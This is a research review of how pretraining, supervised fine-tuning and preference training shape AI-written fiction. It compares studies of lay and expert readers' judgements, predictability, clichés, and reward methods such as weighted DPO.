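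The argument from The New Yorker is stronger. In all four families, the trained model's style was further from the magazine's than the base model's was, though the researchers point out that the base model's style partly matched the magazine's because it varied so widely. The trained models' stories were also more evenly paced than the human authors' stories, in every family and for every source. A good editor might well have toned down the emotion in the base model's stories, but the steady pace and uniform style are harder to see as good editing.

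The researchers make no claim about the quality of the stories, because no readers took part. They also can't say which part of the training data caused the changes, though they mention raters' preferences and the businesslike prose of the instruction data as possible causes. Their measuring tools were trained mostly on web text, which may exaggerate how much literary writing differs from other writing. The classifier was only 66% accurate at sorting sentences into conflict, surprise, neutral and everything else, but based on a simulation, its errors seem to shrink the gap between human and trained text.

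### Themes and plots

*Narrative Flattening* measures stories sentence by sentence, so it can't detect a lesson or a tidy plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) studied whole stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each of 10,272 human stories from published anthologies into a writing prompt. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each story, including its own. One question was whether the narrator comments on the theme. Two people checked 240 of the answers and agreed with Gemini slightly more than with each other.

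| | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophical questions | 34% | 59% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the story | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion appears mainly in named feelings | 29% | 8% |

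The AI stories are more accessible than the human stories in that they explain their themes, have simpler plots, and use fewer flashbacks and jumps in time. It is less clear that they are easier to read, because they have denser sensory description and less dialogue, and readers have to infer fear from details such as a tight chest and a dimming lamp.

Whether the models' fiction is more sentimental depends on what "sentimental" means. The models name feelings much less often than human writers do, contrary to the idea that AI fiction announces its emotions. Instead, their narrators explain what the emotions mean, and nearly half of their stories end in acceptance. The stories are not reliably cheerful, and 88% of Gemini's have a bleak and oppressive setting. Claude's stories escalate less than the other models' and tend to end quietly, while GPT's often leave it unclear whether the characters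 have reconciled.

These results suggest that many of the sentences labeled neutral in *Narrative Flattening* may convey feeling indirectly, through descriptions of throats, hands and weather. A classifier that looks for expressed emotion could miss such cues. Some of the apparent loss of emotion would then be a change in how trained models convey it. Nobody has tested this, and the two studies used different models.

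Russell and colleagues did not test base models, so they can't show that training caused any of these habits. Their prompts may also be one reason the models' narrators spell out the theme. Each prompt was meant to preserve the original story's characters, setting and thematic direction, so a model began with a theme that the human author may only have found while writing. A fairer test would give human writers the same prompts, or give the models prompts with no theme.

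### Predictable endings and small-town reconciliations

A tidy plot should also make a story's ending easier to guess. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Spoiler Alert* by stopping after each sentence of a story and having a language model write 100 possible endings. A second model compared each guess with the real ending. Their score is the share of wrong guesses, averaged over the story.

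| | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorker stories | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Workshop stories | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar stories | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Stories by ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

In the last fifth of an AI story, nearly four in five of the language model's guesses were right. Amateur stories were also much easier to guess than New Yorker stories, so popular fiction has predictable endings too, though less so than AI stories. But the model may guess AI endings well because it would have written similar ones, and a human reader might be less successful. Sui and colleagues asked five experts to rate the tension in six generated stories, and the ratings rose with the score (rank correlation 0.66). With only six stories, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

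An AI judge may even reward these endings. On EQ-Bench, a leaderboard where a model scores fiction on 22 criteria, GPT-5.2's stories scored 83.8 and the New Yorker stories 78.6. Sui and colleagues point out that none of the criteria directly measures tension. If a developer used a judge like this to label preference pairs, training could make plots tidier even if no lay readers voted.

AI plots had similar faults before this. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that GPT-4 reached the last two turning points of a story too early, and that its stories were less suspenseful than human ones, increasingly so from the midpoint on.

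*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found the most sentimental plots. It studied 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt gave only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words. For almost every country, the typical story is about someone who lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. The stories favour nostalgia and reconciliation, sanitise real-world conflicts, and resolve emotions without much struggle. But asking for a story typical of a country may invite tradition and festivals, and the model is small and now old.

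Romance is almost absent from these stories. Lay taste doesn't easily explain this, because romance is among the best-selling kinds of popular fiction. Training to avoid sexual content is a more likely cause, and it would also fit Hamilton and Mimno's suspicion that models learn to imitate the safest fiction in their training data.

None of these studies counts happy endings in stories from a base model and from the same model after training, which would be the simplest test of whether training makes fiction more positive.

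### Habits from other kinds of answer

Even where training makes fiction more accessible, raters may not have wanted it to be. In Interconnects, Lambert points out that most ChatGPT users want to take in information quickly, while good writing often takes longer to process. Raters who reward clear, complete answers to factual questions could teach a model to state its main point and leave no questions open. A model that did the same in a story would explain the theme and resolve the plot.

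*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on measures of grammar and vocabulary that place information-heavy prose at one end of a scale and fiction towards the other. After tuning, press and academic writing stayed roughly where they were, while fiction moved further away from them. This is some evidence against the idea that fiction simply takes on the manner of factual answers, since its grammar might then have moved closer to that of factual prose. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the tuned version failed completely on some texts. A model could also learn from factual answers to explain its themes without picking up their grammar. A developer could test this by training a base model on preference pairs that contain no stories, and counting how often its narrators explain the theme before and after.

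## Whether this training explains success with lay readers

Post-training changes a model's fiction, and lay readers often choose that fiction over human writing, but the training may not be why they choose it. Readers may prefer an AI text because it has fewer mistakes, because the human text it is compared with is weak, or because of a habit the model learned by imitation. A single win rate can't distinguish these causes. A blind comparison is more informative if it varies the readers or the model's training while keeping the human texts the same.

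### Experts and lay readers on the same pairs

Chakrabarty and colleagues varied both. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang, and had 28 trained writers and three AI systems imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. Writers and systems received the same prompt, with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene to write. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of their 150 passages with an AI version of the same scene.

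Three expert readers and 19 lay readers judged each pair. They chose which excerpt was better written and, after seeing the author's original passage, which was closer to the author's style. They had to justify each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers then repeated the test with versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on individual authors' books. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader chose the AI text.

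| AI system | Quality, experts | Quality, lay readers | Style, experts | Style, lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Weak human writing can't explain why the two groups disagreed about GPT-4o, because both read the same pairs. Careless reading can't explain it either. A reader who picks at random chooses the AI text half the time, so carelessness would move the lay figure towards 50%, and it was 62%. If half of the lay readers' choices had been random, the other half must have favoured GPT-4o about 74% of the time to produce that figure. Lay readers did disagree with one another a great deal about quality. Their agreement score was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale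 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The paper's headline statistics make the experts' preference look stronger than it was. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality with prompted systems and describes the experts' preferences as six- to eight-fold. But its statistical model counts each judgement twice, once for the chosen excerpt and once for the rejected one, which squares the odds. Averaged over the three systems, experts chose the human excerpt 73% of the time, or about 2.7 times as often as the AI one.

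The differences between the three systems don't fit the claim neatly. If a style tuned to lay votes both attracts lay readers and repels experts, a system that shows one effect should also show the other. Yet Claude did about as well as GPT-4o with lay readers and far better with experts, while Gemini did as badly as GPT-4o with experts and gained no advantage with lay readers. Experts were apparently put off by something other than what attracted lay readers. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result, because each system wrote only 50 excerpts and was compared with a different set of human excerpts. The published margins of error account for differences between readers but not between excerpts.

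The companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, gives different figures for the same writing task. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs and the AI text in 62.2% of fine-tuned pairs. The figures differ mainly because this paper counts pairs, each decided by majority vote, rather than individual judgements. If three readers each independently have a 73% chance of choosing the human text, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time. In the same way, the experts' 58% preference for the fine-tuned model becomes about 62%.

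Voting doesn't explain the companion paper's lay figures, which were 56% for the AI text with prompting and 69% after fine-tuning. With five independent voters per pair, the larger study's rates would have produced about 64% and 84%. The companion paper's 131 lay readers seem to have leaned less towards AI than the larger study's 516. The paper describes them as having no clear preference with prompting. It also found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, whereas the larger study found a 12-point gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

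### After training on an author's books

For the second test, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought e-books of the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from their descriptions, leaving out the passage that the writers had been asked to imitate. This was supervised fine-tuning, so nobody compared two answers at this stage. Each model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with the three human excerpts for that author from the first test.

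Fine-tuning removed most of the recognisable AI style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. One scene in the style of Tony Tulathimutte is about a man named Kant who announces by email that he is gay and is disappointed when everyone takes it well. The prompted GPT-4o wrote a version that compares the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ends with an explanation that this is a hero's journey with no villain. All three experts preferred the human version to it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote long, profane, self-mocking sentences, and all three experts preferred its version to the same human text.

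These results partly support the claim that preference training explains the models' success. The default style put experts off far more than lay readers, as we would expect if developers had tuned it to lay taste. For GPT-4o, the two groups were 43 points apart on quality. After the researchers trained the default style out of the model, the gap shrank to 12 points, mostly because experts switched from preferring the human writing to preferring the model's.

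But lay approval also rose, from 62% for the prompted GPT-4o to 70% for the fine-tuned one. If preference training had made the default style the one lay readers like best, their approval should have fallen when fine-tuning moved the model away from it. A defender of the claim could answer that developers tune one style for all kinds of request, and that the penalty in RLHF keeps a model near its starting point. The default could then be a compromise that lay readers like better than the untuned model's style, but not best of all. Read made the stronger claim that AI prose is optimized to be what most people prefer in such tests.

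Several differences between the two tests make the rise in lay approval harder to interpret:

- **The authors differ.** The prompted test covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned test 30. This probably isn't the main reason for the rise, because when the researchers compared the two tests author by author, approval for quality rose for 24 of the 30. The median rise was 13.4 points. These figures pool both groups, but about seven in eight of the fine-tuned judgements came from lay readers. Part of the rise may come from replacing a mixture of three systems with GPT-4o alone.
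- **The fine-tuned texts had an extra edit.** The researchers had an ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts. They describe no such edit for the human excerpts. Lay readers who care about smooth prose may have been responding partly to this.
- **The fine-tuned model had more to learn from.** It had trained on all of an author's books, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. It had also practised exactly this task, writing a short passage from a description.
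- **The texts are short imitations.** A passage of 450 words has little room for a plot, so the tidy endings and explained themes of longer AI stories had less chance to please or annoy anyone.

A more basic difficulty is that GPT-4o had already been through all of OpenAI's post-training before it was fine-tuned on books. The fine-tuned models may get their coherence from preference training and their style from the books. Lay readers could be responding to both, so the 70% doesn't show how much preference training contributed. A better test would be to fine-tune a base model on the same books.

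It is also unclear whether training on the books taught the models each author's craft or only removed the models' default style. If they had learned craft, more text might have helped, but approval was unrelated to the amount of text, even though the researchers had 0.9 million tokens for Tulathimutte and 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. This slightly favours the second explanation, although even the smallest collection may have been enough to learn from.

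### Clichés and the experts' dislike

The researchers also tried to find out what the experts were reacting to. They had Claude list the clichés in each excerpt, kept those that two of the researchers independently accepted, and measured the share of words these clichés made up. Excerpts with more clichés tended to have higher detector scores (correlation 0.60). Experts were less likely to choose excerpts with higher detector scores, and Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for 16% of this effect. Three measured features together account for about 25%. Most of the experts' dislike therefore came from something else, such as over-explanation, which they criticize in their written reasons.

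Lay readers didn't penalise text that the detector recognised as AI, but this mostly repeats the main result. The detector scored nearly all human excerpts near 0 and nearly all prompted AI excerpts near 1, so asking whether readers dislike high scores is almost the same as asking whether they dislike the AI texts. To find out whether lay readers enjoy familiar phrases, researchers would have to compare AI texts that contain many clichés with ones that contain few.

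### Is it just easier to read?

Preference training may explain less of AI writing's success with lay readers than ease of reading does. Lay readers in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* often said they chose a text because it flowed well, was better organised or was "easier to follow". They called passages moving or beautiful without explaining what made them so. The experts wrote longer justifications, averaging 126 words to the lay readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax. One lay reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were so unbearably long, though Wallace is known for long sentences.

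These reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so a reader who says a text flows well may be repeating the instructions. Readers who like easy prose also don't always prefer the AI text. One lay reader preferred a human excerpt to the fine-tuned model's passage about Kant, because the human excerpt used simple language and the AI version was "hard to grasp at first".

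The default AI style may not be easier to read. Detector scores had a small negative correlation (−0.23) with what Chakrabarty and colleagues call readability ease. On the usual readability scales, a higher number means easier text, so the AI excerpts would have been slightly harder to read. That would fit the dense sensory description that Russell and colleagues found in AI stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead take the correlation to mean that AI text has simpler syntax.

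The researchers' sample excerpts include a scene imitating Han Kang, in which a woman gives birth alone in winter and the baby dies. Claude's prompted version opens by comparing the night to a blade of ice against the mother's spine. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o's version, she fills a large rice bowl with water and puts it on the gas to boil. Readers preferred this much plainer passage to the human-written ones in 64 of 72 judgements. If lay readers want plain prose, fine-tuning on Han Kang's books suited them better than the default.

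### What different readers value

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for ease of reading in the texts themselves and not in readers' explanations. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text. These include average sentence length, a readability index, variety of vocabulary, the connections between themes, changes of emotion, and how predictable a language model found the text. Their starting point is that a reader, j, adds up the features of a text with personal weights:

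U_j(x) = w_j1 × x_1 + w_j2 × x_2 + … + w_j17 × x_17

Here x_1 to x_17 are the text's features, and each w is how much one feature matters to that reader. Two careful readers can rank the same two stories differently because their weights differ.

To estimate the weights, the researchers turned each reader's ratings into pairs of texts, with one rated above the other, and calculated the difference in every feature. They trained a separate random forest for each reader to predict the preferred text from these differences. A random forest combines the answers of many small decision trees and can represent tastes that a simple sum of the features would miss. The researchers then recorded how much each feature helped the trees separate preferred texts from the others, and grouped readers with similar results.

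The readers fell into two groups. The first, mainly lay readers, cared most about readability and rich language, including varied vocabulary. The second, mainly experts, cared more about the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and movement of emotion. Marco and colleagues conclude that studies of AI fiction contradict each other largely because they use different kinds of readers.

A liking for varied vocabulary fits the trained models rather well, since Karouzos and colleagues found much greater lexical variety in Olmo 3's stories after SFT. But a random forest's importance scores can show that a feature matters to a reader without showing whether the reader wants more or less of it. Readability gets a high score both for someone who loves easy texts and for someone who loves difficult ones, so the scores alone don't show that the lay group wanted easier prose.

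The groups may reflect the texts as well as the readers, because each of the five datasets had only one kind of reader. Of the 78 lay readers, 68 were business students who rated film synopses, and ten were paid online workers who rated short stories. Literary experts rated different synopses and stories on different scales. In principle, a feature could matter more to the experts simply because it varied more among the texts they read. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving experts and lay readers the same pairs of texts.

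Marco and colleagues also cite research that measured originality with an index that falls as more of a text can be reassembled from snippets found on the web. Professional writers scored about 66% higher than language models, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30%. If experts value originality more than lay readers do, preference training could widen the gap between the two groups' judgments by making the models' writing less appealing to experts, even if it didn't appeal to any more lay readers.

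### Accessible poems and explicit themes

Porter and Machery (2024) gave much the same explanation for the lay preference in an earlier study of poetry. They found that lay readers rated AI poems above poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare. They suggested that the AI poems were more accessible and that readers could mistake a human poem's complexity for incoherence. The human poems were not weak, but a 400-year-old poem is harder for a modern reader than a new one, whether a person or an AI wrote the new poem.

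Sears and Weisberg (2026) studied a similar question in fiction. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told readers that a person or an AI had written the story, which was sometimes untrue. Readers often rated the AI stories more highly. *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the research, reports that 1,498 people found the AI story better and more absorbing than the human one. They also rated either kind of story more highly if they believed a person had written it.

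Each reader in this study saw only one story, and the AI stories still did well. Their success therefore doesn't depend on readers choosing blind between two texts, much as raters do when they produce preference pairs. That similarity is part of the case for attributing AI's success with lay readers to preference training. However, the study used only three stories on each side, so a single very good or very bad one could have decided the result. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since the researchers generated the AI stories.

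Weisberg has speculated that AI writing is clearer and easier to process, and noted that the AI stories usually stated their themes while the human ones left readers to infer them. Russell and colleagues measured the same habit of stating themes in newer models. Ease of reading is compatible with preference training as an explanation, whereas weak human writing is a competing one. Readers might like a story because it states its theme, and the model might state themes because raters rewarded clear answers or because it learned the habit from example answers during SFT. Blind tests of finished models can identify what readers enjoy, but they can't show which stage of training produced it.

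The effect of labels suggests that readers value a text more when they believe a person wrote it. If so, an AI story could also succeed by passing for human. Similarly, Read suspects that people taking quizzes choose the passage they think a person wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues never told readers who had written an excerpt, but some readers may have guessed.

### Skill and weak opponents

Models may also win because they write competently and many people don't. The human writers in these tests vary widely in skill. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues) compared ChatGPT's stories with stories by 100 students who were not professional writers, whereas *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) used a story by Alberto Moravia, one of Italy's best-known novelists. Farrell's test is demanding but small, with 20 readers, two ChatGPT-4o stories and one story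 by Moravia. A reader choosing a favourite at random would pick an AI story two times in three.

Marco and colleagues list earlier studies along with who wrote the human texts and who judged them. When literary experts judged, the human texts were by professionals, and the humans won. In one of these studies, critics compared synopses by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's, and in another, the human texts were New Yorker stories. When writing students judged other writing students against AI systems, the result was roughly a draw. When lay readers compared a model with average writers, the model won. In most of these studies, readers with more training judged better writers, so the results could look like a difference in taste even if every reader had the same taste.

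Weak human writing in the comparisons can't fully explain AI's success with lay readers. Porter and Machery's lay readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, and the New York Times quiz used passages by famous authors. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the human excerpts for the 30 living authors were the same in both tests, so the change after fine-tuning must have come from the AI text. But the writers were imitating someone else in a few hundred words, which may not be what they do best. Lay readers' 62% preference for GPT-4o was measured against imitations by talented writers early in their careers, so it doesn't show that readers would prefer GPT-4o to those writers' own stories.

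Skill alone can't explain why lay readers and experts disagree about the default style, because a model that simply wrote better should also have won over the experts. Skill might still explain it if the two groups value different skills. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), one of the studies that Marco and colleagues list, found that the best commercial models matched or beat writing students in fluency and coherence, while the students were better at creativity and subtle humour. If lay readers mostly reward fluency, they would favour the model, while experts who look for creativity and humour would not.

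Experts sometimes reward fluency too. In an interview after the study for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, one of the 28 writers said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. Choosing quickly between short passages may encourage any reader to do this. If so, lay readers' choices partly reflect the task rather than their taste, and trained readers are only somewhat less affected.

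The best evidence that a model can succeed with lay readers without preference training comes from a much smaller model, BART-large, published in 2020. Researchers had fine-tuned it to imitate examples but hadn't trained it on preferences. In one of the datasets that Marco and colleagues use, 68 business students rated its film synopses above the average human writer's. The comparison favored the model, because synopses are short and formulaic, and average writers are easier to beat than skilled ones.

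### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave readers the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of a single model. That comparison would test the claim directly. Researchers could set stories from each version against the same human stories, and ask experts and lay readers to choose without knowing the authors. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Lay readers | Experts |
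|---|---|---|
| Preference training fits lay taste | Approval rises mainly after preference training | Approval stays level or falls at that stage |
| The model learns the appealing style by imitation | Approval rises mainly after SFT | Approval may rise or fall at that stage |
| Training makes the model a better writer | Approval rises | Approval rises at the same stages |
| The human stories are weak | Approval drops when stronger human stories replace them | The same |

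More than one of these explanations could be true. Because the base model is so easy to beat, the important comparison is between the SFT version and the preference-trained one. Even a rise in lay approval after SFT wouldn't fully rule out preference training as a cause if the example answers came from older models trained on preferences.

An AI judge's approval of Olmo 3's stories rose mostly at SFT and very little at DPO, the preference-training stage. If lay readers shared that judge's taste, this would suggest that preference training explains little of the stories' success with them.

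Fein and colleagues trained a reward model only on ordinary readers' choices between stories, yet the AI stories it ranked highest did only slightly better with a different group of ordinary readers. But selecting stories by their scores optimizes for those scores less strongly than training a model on them, so RLHF might have a larger effect.

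## What happens when the training signal is changed

If preference data shapes AI fiction, changing the data, or how training uses it, should change the fiction. Since 2025, researchers have replaced ordinary raters with professional writers or AI judges, and have given extra weight to unusual stories. These experiments are better evidence of cause than comparisons between finished models, but most also change something else, such as the stories the model imitates.

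### Professional writers' edits as a reward

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, based their reward on corrections instead of raters' choices. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that trained writers had edited, with about eight changes to each. The original and edited versions form a preference pair with much the same content, and the edited version counts as the better one. Each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. One paragraph describes a narrator waiting for a call in a car during a storm. The editor's changes included cutting a clause in which the rain drums in time with the narrator's heart, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

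The researchers trained reward models to pick the better of two paragraphs, to predict the score of a single paragraph, or to do both. The best model did both and was much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they also trained. The table shows how often the best model, the AI detector Pangram, and GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task, chose the better text in five sets of pairs.

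| Pairs | Expert reward | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages by acclaimed authors and AI versions | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Short stories ranked by experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Acclaimed authors and trained writers imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Crowd votes from LM Arena | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

The expert reward averages 74.3%, but the first row inflates this figure, since Pangram, which only detects AI writing, does equally well there. The fourth row is more informative because both texts are by people and Pangram is near chance, yet the reward model still tends to choose the acclaimed author. In the last row, the reward is no better than chance at predicting what visitors to a public chat site preferred. Experts and the crowd may want different things, or the votes may be too noisy to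 predict, since none of the tested systems reached 60% on them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among revisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of both models fine-tuned on the writers' edits revised each draft 20 times by listing weak phrases, proposing replacements and making the changes. The reward model scored every revision, and the researchers dropped any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading writing programmes, ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision.

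The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 2.26 for the original draft. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the two scores were more than a point apart. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among revisions, and only a little from learning to imitate the edits. The same model wrote both revisions of each draft, so comparing them largely isolates the effect of the reward. But the judges came from the same kind of programme as the editors who supplied the training data, and no lay readers ranked the texts, so the experiment can't show whether other readers would dislike the revisions that experts prefer.

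In one example, a narrator gives his first novel to his father, who predicts that his son will be among the great writers. The draft ends by explaining that the father's belief remains a compass. The highest-scoring revision cuts the compass metaphor and ends with the narrator saying he can still hear his father's voice. This ending explains less than the draft's but is just as tender.

Improving the reward may also matter less than improving the content. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model with added passages by award-winning authors and writing students, then used it to score texts written from short and long prompts. With prompts of about 30 words, the language models had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 for the award-winning authors. GPT-4.5, reputedly the best model for writing, did no better than the others. With detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words,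 the newest models reached about 7.0, while writing students given the same details reached 8.6. Readers may therefore dislike AI fiction partly because its content is thin, which a change of style would not fix. These scores should be read with some caution because the researchers had labelled every added passage by an award-winning author as a 10, so the reward model may partly be recognising that kind of prose.

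Alibaba has also used professional writers. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same pairs and explain its choices. They kept its reasoning only when it agreed with the screenwriter whichever continuation came first. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed this test, so a leading AI judge was evidently a poor substitute for these experts. Even so, the researchers added pairs on which several AI models agreed with one another, which means the final reward combines the screenwriters' judgements with those of AI models. The reward model matched human judgements 68% of the time.

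Li and colleagues report that a model trained with this reward wrote better stories than several strong competitors, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their model had also been trained beforehand on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so its lead over Gemini can't be attributed to the screenwriters' judgements alone. Both this study and the editing experiment, which was run by Salesforce and Microsoft researchers, describe research systems. They don't show whether the companies behind ChatGPT or Claude train their assistants on professional writers' judgements.

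### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept the lay votes and changed what training did with them. The team, mostly from the image-generation company Midjourney, used 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts, paired so that the one with more upvotes was the winner. For each pair, ordinary DPO minimises this quantity:

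loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l))])

Here y_w is the winning story and y_l the losing one, π and π₀ are the trained and starting models as before, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry curve. Chung and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight for the winning story:

new loss = δ_w × loss

The weight δ_w measures how far the winner deviates from the other stories written for the same prompt. The researchers calculate it in four steps:

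1. They use an embedding model to find each story's average distance in content from the others.
2. They rescale these averages so that the most typical story gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1.
3. They do the same with a second embedding model that represents style, and multiply the square roots of the two values.
4. They rescale the results so that the weights for each prompt average 1.

Ignoring style, suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The second step gives 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the last gives weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. The model therefore learns nothing when the most typical story wins its pair, while a win by the most unusual story counts more than twice as much as in ordinary DPO.

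The weights can offset or reverse a majority preference, but training still exaggerates any preference that remains after weighting. Suppose again that readers prefer the familiar ending A to the rarer ending B by 60 to 40. If each win for B counts 1.5 times as much as a win for A, the weighted votes are equal, and training leaves the two endings in their original proportions. If each win for B counts twice as much, B leads by 80 to 60. A perfectly trained model with β = 0.1 that started by writing both endings equally often would then write B about 95% of the time.

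To test the method, the researchers had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. The best version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, came close to the Reddit writers' diversity of content and fell slightly short of their diversity of style. Its predicted upvote score was slightly below that of GPT-4o instructed to make each story unlike its earlier ones. With Llama, weighting by content alone reduced quality, as measured by this score, compared with ordinary DPO, but weighting by both content and style did not.

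These automatic measures are somewhat biased towards the method. The same embedding models set the weights and measured diversity, and the predicted scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with real upvotes. Five of the researchers therefore also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written each set. Some judgements in each comparison were undecided.

| | Weighted DPO | GPT-4o | Weighted DPO | Ordinary DPO |
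|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the best story | 68% | 24% | 50% | 34% |
| More diverse | 100% | 0% | 62% | 26% |

The difference in quality between weighted and ordinary DPO could be due to chance. The judges read summaries, which keep the plot but lose the prose, so their choices can't show whether the writing became less accessible or less sentimental.

One prompt was a line of dialogue telling a frightened lover that he is king now. In three of GPT-4o's four stories, a wife or lover reassures a new king or manager who doubts himself. The weighted model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill someone, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a child who meets sea spirits while diving. The diving story has little obvious connection to the prompt, so some of the added variety may come from following the request less closely.

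Even with ordinary DPO, without the weights, the models that Chung and colleagues trained on Reddit votes wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other commercial models in the test. Training on lay readers' choices is therefore not enough to produce the sameness of commercial AI fiction. The researchers suggest that their models stayed varied because people had written many different stories for each prompt. However, DPO often reduced diversity compared with the SFT model it started from. The comparison with GPT-4o is also rough, because the models differ in size and in almost everything about their training.

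Another result favours the lay-taste explanation. The model that predicted upvotes, trained only on votes for Reddit stories, scored the commercial models' stories higher than the Reddit writers' own. If its predictions are right, Reddit voters would like the commercial style even though their votes didn't produce it. But the predictions may be unreliable, because polished AI prose is quite unlike the amateur stories the model was trained on.

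### Other ways to reward variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), a method by Lanchantin and colleagues, gets a similar effect by choosing the pairs differently. It takes a pool of answers to one prompt and selects a good, unusual one as the winner and a poor, typical one as the loser. Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with their own method on smaller versions of the Reddit data. DivPO's stories usually scored slightly higher on quality. They were less diverse than those from weighted DPO and only a little more diverse than those from ordinary DPO. DivPO also needs more stories than it trains on, because it discards the ones it doesn't select.

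Weighted DPO lost quality when the dataset had at most four stories per prompt, because too many winners had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the added diversity. When a prompt has only two stories, they are equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1, as in ordinary DPO. At least half the prompts in the Reddit data had only two stories, so the method's effect must have come from the more popular prompts. A developer who collects just two answers per request, as in the usual preference pair, would gain nothing from the weighting.

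Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe two further methods. Creative Preference Optimization, by Ismayilzada and colleagues, adds signals for novelty and surprise to DPO to encourage originality as well as variety. Paech and colleagues trained models to avoid specific overused words and phrases, which was about 90% effective and reduced quality by less than 1%. This may do less for variety overall, because models that can't use a banned name tend to overuse another one instead.

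### Imitation without preferences

A developer could also skip the votes and change the examples. The survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues showed that this can restore variety, and they also tried it on models that started out too varied. They compare how often two answers to the same prompt match:

R = C(model) / C(people)

C is the probability that two independent answers are the same or, for longer texts, their average similarity. R is above 1 if the model's answers are less varied than people's, and below 1 if they are more varied. On programming problems, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across four models before fine-tuning, with two models more varied than people and two less varied. After fine-tuning on people's solutions, all four were closer to 1.

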